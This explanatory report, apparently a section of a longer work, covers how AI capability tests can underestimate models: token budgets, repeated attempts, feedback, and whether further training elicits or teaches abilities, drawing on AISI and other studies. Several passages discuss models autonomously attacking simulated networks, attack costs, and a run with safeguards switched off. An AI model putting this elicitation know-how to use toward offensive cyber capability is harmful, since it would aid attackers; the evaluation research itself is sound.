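An older model might do better than it has so far if it could practise. Berman's team found that most models did about equally well on their first try at two simple control tasks, but newer models improved more on later tries. A test with a single try would have missed most of that difference. Running older models through the Artificial Analysis test, with the same five practice runs, would help show whether testers had overlooked an ability in older models or whether it arrived with newer ones.

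In the robot test that 华尔街见闻 described, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it failed to lift it. When the testers told it to hold the pot by the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model could already carry out the movement, but the testers had told it where to grip, so its success is evidence of only part of the ability the task required.

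## Abilities that appear with more computation per task

A model with suitable tools can still fail a task because the testers stopped it too soon. Test-time computation is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. Testers usually limit it with a token budget, though some limit steps, time or money instead.

### One long attempt or several shorter ones

In serial computation, the model uses all the computation allotted to a task on one long attempt, in which it can explore, find a mistake and try something else. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffold has it summarise its earlier steps and replaces them with the summary. McFadyen and colleagues did this whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens.

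In parallel computation, the model makes several separate attempts, each with a share of the budget. This raises the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@k), but only if each attempt is long enough. If a task takes 30 million tokens, ten attempts of 10 million tokens each will all fail, while one attempt of 100 million might succeed. Someone also has to identify the attempt that worked.

A model can use a budget of this size without writing millions of words, because the budget includes the text the model reads, and it normally rereads the accumulated history at every step. With a history of 100,000 tokens, 100 steps use 10 million tokens.

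### Why long tasks fail first

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up to the McFadyen paper, compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any tested model needed to solve it. Across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking puzzles, token use rose roughly in proportion to human time, with a fitted exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0 (1 would mean exact proportion). AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, but these are only a rough guide because they rise much faster than human time.

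Suppose a hypothetical model needs at least 2 million tokens for each hour a task would take a person. With a budget of 10 million tokens, it could not finish any task longer than five hours, however capable it was. The budget would not affect short tasks, and a tester might conclude that the model lacked the ability to do long ones.

The 20-hour, 32-step attack in "The Last Ones" is an example of a long task. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with up to 100 million. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

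Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a model may need more tokens. Some tasks have long outputs, such as a large program, which takes many tokens just to write out. Extra reasoning can also raise the model's chance of success on a given task. A mathematics problem with a numerical answer could in principle take one token, so a model that solves it only after a million tokens of reasoning has benefited from the extra computation. A test with too small a token budget can miss either kind of success.

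### The hacking tests of March 2026

Until late 2025, giving a model more computation per task rarely changed the result, as in METR's experiment with GPT-4. Longer runs mostly just cost more, because models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from errors.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that newer models continued to improve on hacking tasks at budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older ones gained less. AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both compressed long histories to keep them manageable.

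About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took twice as many additional tokens as the one before. The tests covered only hacking, and the samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely. AISI also could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, although the old and new models used the same type of scaffold.

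The runs were fairly cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to about $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. The main expense is repeating the runs. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model.

Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In an invented example, a run of 10 million tokens costs $2 and succeeds 2% of the time, so each success costs $100. A run of 30 million tokens costs $6 and succeeds 20% of the time, or $30 per success. A run of 50 million tokens costs $10 and succeeds 25% of the time, or $40 per success. AISI suggests finding the token budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid wasting money. That budget helps estimate what an attack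 would cost, but it does not give the model's best performance, which in this example comes at 50 million tokens.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, offers a possible reason for the change. During reinforcement learning, a model trains on attempts of limited length, say 100,000 tokens. Early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 apparently gained little from working longer than they had in training. Some recent models keep improving far past that point, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. This explanation fits the results from AISI and Irregular, but outsiders can't easily check it because they don't know how much computation developers used per task in training.

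### Seven benchmarks and two kinds of feedback

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues extended the work beyond hacking. Their main experiment ran Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 in the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks. TerminalBench has command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro has real software problems, and FrontierMath has expert-level mathematics problems. Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions in many subjects, and HealthBench scores medical answers against criteria written by doctors.

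Each model attempted every task five times under each of two conditions. In one, it received only an acknowledgement after submitting an answer. In the other, it learned whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, its score) and could continue if the answer was wrong. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended early if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

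The team also reused AISI's earlier results on 71 hacking puzzles and "The Last Ones", bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. In those earlier runs, the model was always told when it had succeeded.

The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the largest one in common use. It also compares using the whole tested budget on one attempt with dividing it equally among ten.

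| Benchmark | Largest common budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points | Success with one attempt | At least one success in ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
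| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

For HealthBench, the gain is in the benchmark's own points, and an answer counts as a success in the last two columns if it scored above the median. The FrontierMath results come from only 12 problems, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data.

Dividing the budget among several attempts helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the models answered questions without tools. On the other three benchmarks, ten attempts did better than one only when the total budget was close to the tested limit, because each attempt needed many tokens to make progress. Newer models generally gained less from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

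Newer models also solved more tasks, and on most benchmarks they solved them more consistently. On all six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed task by task, newer models solved a larger share of tasks in at least two attempts, but they used significantly fewer tokens per solution on only four. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

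### Has the score stopped rising?

A capability curve plots a model's score against its budget. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, let y(t) be the percentage of attempts that succeed within t tokens. A conventional score is one point on this curve, usually the one at the largest budget tested, which is called the cap. McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast the curve is still rising there from the last doubling of the budget:

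g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain from a doubling by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, gives the gain from a tenfold increase at the same rate. If g is below 1 percentage point, the curve counts as having reached a plateau.

Suppose a model scores 42% at 25 million tokens and 45% at 50 million. Then

g = (45 − 42) / 0.301 ≈ 10

The score is rising by about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so 45% is a lower bound on what the model can do with a larger budget. The curve could flatten or steepen, so the score at 500 million tokens may not be 55%.

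By this test, all ten models that tried the hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. But on HealthBench, every model reached a plateau within 16,000 tokens.

The threshold of 1 point for g is strict for a small benchmark. On FrontierMath, each curve summarises 60 attempts, so one extra success during the last doubling adds 1.7 points and gives a g of about 5.5. A single late success can therefore decide whether a model passes or fails the test. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and 500 attempts, two late successes are needed to exceed the threshold.

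A curve can also be flat because the tested budgets were too small. A test of "The Last Ones" that counted only complete takeovers and stopped at 10 million tokens would give g = 0 and count as a plateau, even though Mythos Preview can complete the attack with a larger budget. Counting completed steps reduces this problem because it shows progress long before the first full success.

Performance can also plateau because of how a test ends. On HealthBench, at least 99.5% of attempts ended because the model was repeating itself, not because it had run out of tokens. A different scaffold or prompt might have led it to try something new.

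### Reconciling two results for software tasks

AISI reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, but the table lists gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points on them.

Published tests use roughly 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The 25% figure covers a tenfold increase from near the low end of these ranges, while the table starts at the top. A tester who stopped at 1 million tokens would have missed a lot, but one who allowed 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro would have missed little.

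The budget increases in the table also differ widely. On TerminalBench, the budget rose by a factor of only 1.4, from 7.3 million to 10 million, so the gain of 1.3 points is equivalent to about 9 points per tenfold increase, the scale used for g. On SWE-Bench Pro, the budget nearly doubled and the score rose by 0.3 points, which is equivalent to only about 1 point per tenfold increase. Average performance had therefore almost levelled off on SWE-Bench Pro but not on TerminalBench.

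### Gains that depend on feedback and scoring

Some of the improvement came from telling models when they were wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly raised scores by 25.2 points when they were told an answer was wrong and by 9.3 points when they weren't. These results exclude multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying each option. In ordinary use, the person asking a question usually doesn't know the answer and so can't give this feedback.

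For other tasks, the feedback would be available in real use. A program can check whether code passes its tests, and an intruder can usually tell whether an attack has gained access to a machine. Results with feedback are therefore a fair measure of a dangerous capability if the attacker could get the same information, though repeated failures might also alert a defender.

McFadyen and colleagues also scored each attempt by its best answer, even when the model later submitted a worse one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro scores did not fall, because the models kept their correct solutions. In a small pilot, having another language model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so part of the gain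 may be available to ordinary users.

### When more computation adds little or does harm

Extra computation seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Models have fewer ways to check their answers to medical questions. Scores on HealthBench may have plateaued early because the models lacked the necessary knowledge, or because of the scaffold or the language model that graded the answers.

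More reasoning can also lower a score. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks that included web browsing, programming and customer service. For four of the models, they compared a high reasoning setting with a low setting or no reasoning. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy.

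That finding does not contradict AISI's results. The high setting for the Claude models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, whereas AISI extended whole attempts to millions of tokens. Reasoning more before an action also differs from having more chances to act and see the result. Agents that corrected an error partway through a run were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed, but this is a correlation, and agents may recover more often on easier tasks. The models are also from 2025, and the team has paused adding new ones, according to the leaderboard's website, Princeton University's *HAL*.

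*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that returns diminish and that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. AISI's results support the claim of diminishing returns, since each equal gain required another doubling. MIRI's evidence for a plateau is weaker because its trend line joins the average scores of the ten best models at each level of token use. Those models can differ from one level to the next, so the line does not show where any particular model would stop improving.

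### How the budget changes a time horizon

Small token budgets cut off long tasks, so they also shorten a model's estimated time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. At the same budget, the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to a February 2026 estimate.

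AISI chose this low budget and acknowledges that it understates what models can do. A constant budget makes old and new models comparable. Without the limit, too few tasks were hard enough to show where the latest models would begin to fail, so AISI could not calculate their horizons.

In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimated time horizons at larger token budgets by fitting a curve to success rates measured at different token cutoffs. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The estimate for the most capable models rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

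The models also appeared to improve faster when tested with a larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. As an illustration, a 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, although the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period.

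The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the finding that horizons grew. The longest task in the hacking suite takes 12 hours, so the estimate is longer than any task AISI tested. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the human times for well over half the suite are experts' guesses.

Testers could instead try to give a model enough computation for its performance to level off. METR (2026) points out that this gives no well-defined score if performance never levels off. Testers could also choose a score and report how much computation a model needs to reach it, but there is no finite amount to report if the model never reaches that score.

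### Rebuilding whole programs in MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, gives models a large enough budget for projects that would take people weeks. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can run the original, read the documentation and see some of the tests. A task counts as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test, including the hidden ones, which make up 34% of the tests on average.

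Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they failed the official standard, but they covered essentially everything the program does.

Many software benchmarks limit spending to around $1–10 per task. A $10 limit would have ended the gotree run at about 4% of its eventual cost, leaving only an unfinished program. A single run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. MirrorCode's public leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, so even this benchmark would cut off a run that long.

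The models had probably seen some of the original programs in training, which could inflate their scores. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed to rebuild some that did. Memorisation therefore probably does not explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

### When a costly result becomes affordable

A fall in price can make an ability practical without any change to the model. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. At that discount, the $2,600 MirrorCode run would cost $520. In the invented example, the money that once bought 50 million tokens would buy 250 million. If the score continued to rise by 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, it would go from 45% to about 52%.

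Testers also have spending limits. Kapoor's team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000. A well-funded user could have afforded that test, and after an 80% price cut it would cost about $4,000. Even with cheaper tokens, a serial attempt that uses five times as many takes about five times as long at the same speed, which matters if the opportunity is brief.

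A low price can also come from a better model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) tested models on a simulated network with stronger defences than "The Last Ones". Both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the quickest GPT-6.2 Astra run at 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computation. The model had its safeguards switched off and faced no security team, and a setup error gave it a head start. Cheaper tokens alone are unlikely to explain the change, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

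Dollar costs go out of date faster than token counts because prices change often. Kapoor and colleagues report both, using prices as of 24 September 2025. Readers can use the token counts to work out what the same run would cost at current prices.

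## Whether further training brings out an ability or teaches it

Further training changes a model's weights, while raising its token budget does not. If a model fails a test and then passes after a little extra training, the training may only have made correct answers more common, because the original model already produced them occasionally. Or it may have taught the model a method it lacked.

Whether further training brings out an ability or teaches it depends on how many attempts the original model is allowed. Models sample tokens at random, so even a very weak one would eventually write a correct solution given an enormous number of attempts. For testing purposes, the ability was already there if the original model succeeds within a number of attempts that a tester could realistically run.

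Bringing out an ability a model already has tends to take few resources, and many people could do it with a few examples or a better way of sampling answers. Teaching a missing ability usually takes more computation, suitable practice tasks and a way to grade the answers. Fewer people have all of these, so a developer has a better case for discounting the risk when the ability would have to be taught.

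### How reinforcement learning with checkable rewards works

Most of the dispute concerns one kind of training. The developer collects questions whose answers a program can mark. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists exact answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as examples. The model writes a group of answers to each question, which differ because of the random sampling. The program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, GRPO, then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

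advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage less probable. The updated model then answers the next batch of questions.

If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model with a 1% chance of success gets at least one right answer in about 15% of groups, and a model with a 0.1% chance does so in under 2%. This is the main theoretical reason to expect the method only to strengthen abilities a model already has. The argument is incomplete, though, because a model may improve on easier questions first and then start to succeed on harder ones.

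In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes using this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from a model that had only been through pre-training and did not first show it any worked solutions. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the required format. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

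During training, the model's average single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to a later revision of the paper. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. Its answers also grew much longer, with more checking and more changes of approach. When DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length at step 8,200, answer length and accuracy both jumped.

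A tester who had seen only the 15.6% score would have badly underestimated how well this model could do after further training. But the two scores don't show whether training taught it anything, because a model that averages 15.6% might solve most of the questions at least once if given several hundred attempts at each.

### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing how models did on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. They gave the models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The table shows one model's scores on 821 competition problems, kept out of the training set, as training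 progressed. The model is Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training steps | Success with one attempt | At least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

An invented example shows how both columns can be right. Before training, a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on one attempt. Training raises that chance to 90% for the first problem and lowers it to zero for the second. The average score on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but with 256 attempts the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

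The lists of solved problems fit this explanation. On the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original model solved 19 of those 20.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses at a problem would have about a 64% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solved problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the original model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, after removing questions that were easy to guess, they found valid reasoning for five of six. These samples are small, but the programming results support the findings,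 since a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning does not take a model beyond what its base model can do. Their evidence is good for the models and training runs they examined, which were fairly small. The run in the table used about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of DeepSeek's total, on a much smaller model. They also left open whether a model given far more training would eventually overtake its base model.

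They found a different result for distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one. A distilled model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. Fine-tuning can therefore add a new ability when the training examples contain it.

### Better sampling without training

One correct answer in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is right. Karan and Du (2025) overcame this problem in *Reasoning with Sampling* by improving single answers without any further training or a checker.

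The method favours whole answers that the model already assigns a high probability. It raises the probability of each answer to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The program cannot calculate this for every possible answer, so it approximates. After generating each block of text, it picks a random point in the text so far, rewrites everything after that point and compares the probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which to keep. It repeats the rewriting step ten times per block.

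The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Favouring likely tokens one at a time | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

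In mathematics, the method recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Since the weights never changed and nobody supplied an answer, this is stronger evidence of an existing ability than success after training would be. Low temperature, a standard setting that favours likely tokens, recovered two-thirds of the gain on its own. Much of the apparent effect of training therefore came from comparing the trained model with a poorly sampled baseline.

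The new method generated nearly nine times as many tokens, which is affordable for most uses. Its largest advantage over reinforcement learning came with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, which scored 73.2% in programming with the new method and 13.4% after reinforcement learning. That result is weaker evidence because the training had made the model worse than it was at the start.

### Random rewards and leaked questions

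If training mainly brings out existing behaviour, the rewards might not need to be accurate. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the correct rewards with inaccurate ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH500 before this training. Correct rewards added 29.1 percentage points, rewards for particular wrong answers added 24.1, and rewards given at random added 21.4.

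A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any from it. The revised version of the paper traces the gain to GRPO's limit on the size of each update, which creates a bias that can strengthen behaviour that was already common. One such behaviour in this model was writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without.

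That change explains only part of the 21.4-point gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the score by 11.5 points, to 60.9%. The result also depended on the model, since bad rewards usually did nothing for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

Leaked test questions are one possible reason for the difference. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On the 2025 contest, which took place after the models' training data ended, weak and bad rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contamination makes reinforcement learning results on Qwen models unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes changes inside the model that switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

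Leaks may not fully explain the effect of random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data believed to be new to Qwen2.5-Math, and attributes the effect mainly to changes in how varied the model's outputs are. A tester can avoid part of this dispute by using questions written after the model's training data ends.

### A thousand examples or thirteen numbers

Other researchers measured how little training is enough to improve a model's reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 questions with written reasoning. It beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Adding the word "Wait" when the model tried to stop made it continue, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%. LIMO, a 2025 study by Ye and colleagues, also found that about a thousand examples were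 enough.

The thesis *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) treats the s1 work as evidence that reasoning is latent in pre-trained weights. The 1,000 examples seem too few to teach mathematics from nothing, but they could still teach a useful habit, such as checking an answer before submitting it. The starting model had also already been through its developer's own post-training.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) limited how much Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could learn by keeping its weights fixed and training only a few numbers that adjust how the model uses them.

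| Numbers trained | Average on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

The thirteen trained numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as a short phrase, yet they produced two-thirds of the full gain. That is far too little space to store new mathematical knowledge, so nearly all of that knowledge must already have been in the model. Training still took a lot of computation, because the model had to write thousands of answers, which a program checked against the known solutions. Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers than Llama models, and mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training.

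Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which teams keep the same chassis and engine but make the car much faster. The article accepts that post-training can teach skills, and says the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new. Researchers rarely know everything in a large model's pre-training data.

### Tasks on which the base model fails

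The best evidence that training teaches an ability would be a task that the trained model can do but the original model cannot do in any practical number of attempts. ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, reported such gains from prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), those gains came on puzzles about shapes made of letters, which the original model did poorly on. *RL Grokking Recipe* trained a model in stages on a family of artificial programming puzzles until the model solved all of them.

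Such results leave open whether the pre-training data contained something similar. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by creating all the pre-training data. They invented rules for shortening strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", and pre-trained a small model on chains that applied one rule at a time. The model then had to reduce longer strings to one letter within 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems one step at a time would have exceeded that limit, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

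With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pre-trained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. Because the team knew every rule, it could check that the shortcuts were valid. The shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single steps only after about 12,500. A shorter run would have shown the model only getting better at using the existing steps.

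The team repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. The starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits that were short enough to simplify one step at a time within the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four levels of increasing difficulty, with 16 attempts each. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used a kind of shortcut that it had never seen or needed in training.

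This is good evidence that training can create a new method. It is weaker evidence about what the starting model could achieve, because the team made problems hard by limiting the length of the answer. With a higher token limit, the starting model might have simplified many of the longer circuits one step at a time, and a tester could then have found the ability without any training. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts is also consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3% on each problem.

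### Combining skills

The shortcuts combined steps that the model already knew, and several groups have studied when training can produce such combinations. A 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine two skills it already has. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after training but usually failed problems that needed two of them together. They stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy.

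*Select and Improve* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Its models had to solve chains of three to five small problems, carrying each result forward. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two problems, but did nothing if the model had only seen the problems separately. Similarly, Abdulsalam and colleagues found that their model learned shortcuts reliably only if its pre-training data contained runs of consecutive shortening steps. The same number of scattered steps was not enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, though training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

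This matters for dangerous abilities, many of which consist of long sequences of ordinary steps. A model that can do each step of an attack separately may need only a little practice combining them, or it may need examples of combined steps that the person training it doesn't have.

The way errors compound over many steps can explain much of the remaining disagreement. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that reinforcement learning makes each small step more reliable, which lets models complete long solutions for the first time. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and requires every one to be right. If training raises the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 95%, the chance of completing the task rises from about 0.1% to about 60%.

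| Steps in the task | Success before training | At least one success in 1,024 attempts before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 63% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 36% |

Training did the same thing in both cases, but a researcher who used five-step tasks would conclude that the model already had the ability, while one who used 20-step tasks would see a new ability appear.

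### Where the question stands in late 2026

Recent studies mostly suggest that further training does both. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) examined 29 word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model could solve all 29, each within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. The study concludes that short training mainly makes existing abilities reliable, while longer training can modestly improve reasoning if the model has room to improve.

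Some developers now account for this when they test pre-trained models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, counts a hard problem as solved if any of many independent attempts succeeds, because these models make formatting errors and their results vary widely between attempts.

Nearly all the controlled experiments used small models and fairly short training. Shao and colleagues limited their hypothesis to the amount of computation that open research projects use. Leading companies train far larger models for longer, and this training may teach them more. Outsiders can't check this without access to the models from before that training.

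A tester with access to a model's weights can still learn a lot about that particular model. If the model succeeds occasionally in a thousand attempts at a task that a program can grade, modest reinforcement learning will probably make it succeed often. If it never succeeds, the tester can check each step separately and try a little training on shorter versions of the task. Failure on the whole task is much less reassuring when the model can already do most of the steps.

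### Predicting emergent abilities by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also help researchers anticipate what future models will be able to do. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly start to improve. Before that point, every model gets roughly the same score, so the scores alone don't show how close models are to gaining the ability.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. With only a few examples in the prompt, their models with 3 billion parameters scored near chance on four benchmarks. Versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters began to improve before their training ended. After fine-tuning, the smaller models showed the improvement too, and more examples brought it out in weaker models still. The team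 described a model's score with this formula:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pre-training loss, where lower is better. B is the score from guessing, and A is how fast the score rises once the ability appears. E is the loss at which that happens. It depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

The team fine-tuned saved versions of the 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted k, α and C to the results. It then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict how good a model would have to be to show the ability without fine-tuning.

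The predictions were close on all four benchmarks. The method worked for models with about four times as much training computation on school-level word problems and on MMLU, but only about twice as much on the other two. If each new generation of models used four times the computation of the last, testers would get at most one generation's warning. Snell and colleagues say that high-stakes decisions may need much more warning.

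They also tried a harder case, a programming benchmark called APPS on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this because Meta had not trained a Llama 2 model that large.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that emergence comes from all-or-nothing scoring rather than a real change in the models, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. Snell and colleagues still saw a sudden change on two benchmarks when they measured the probability of the correct answer. A tester may care about the all-or-nothing result anyway, because an exploit that almost works does not give an attacker access.

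Snell's team does not know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that the smaller model already had or speeds up the ability's development, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also calls this unclear. The forecast doesn't depend on the answer, as long as the shift is regular. A fine-tuned model's success also points to a present risk, because anyone with the weights and similar data could fine-tune the model in the same way.

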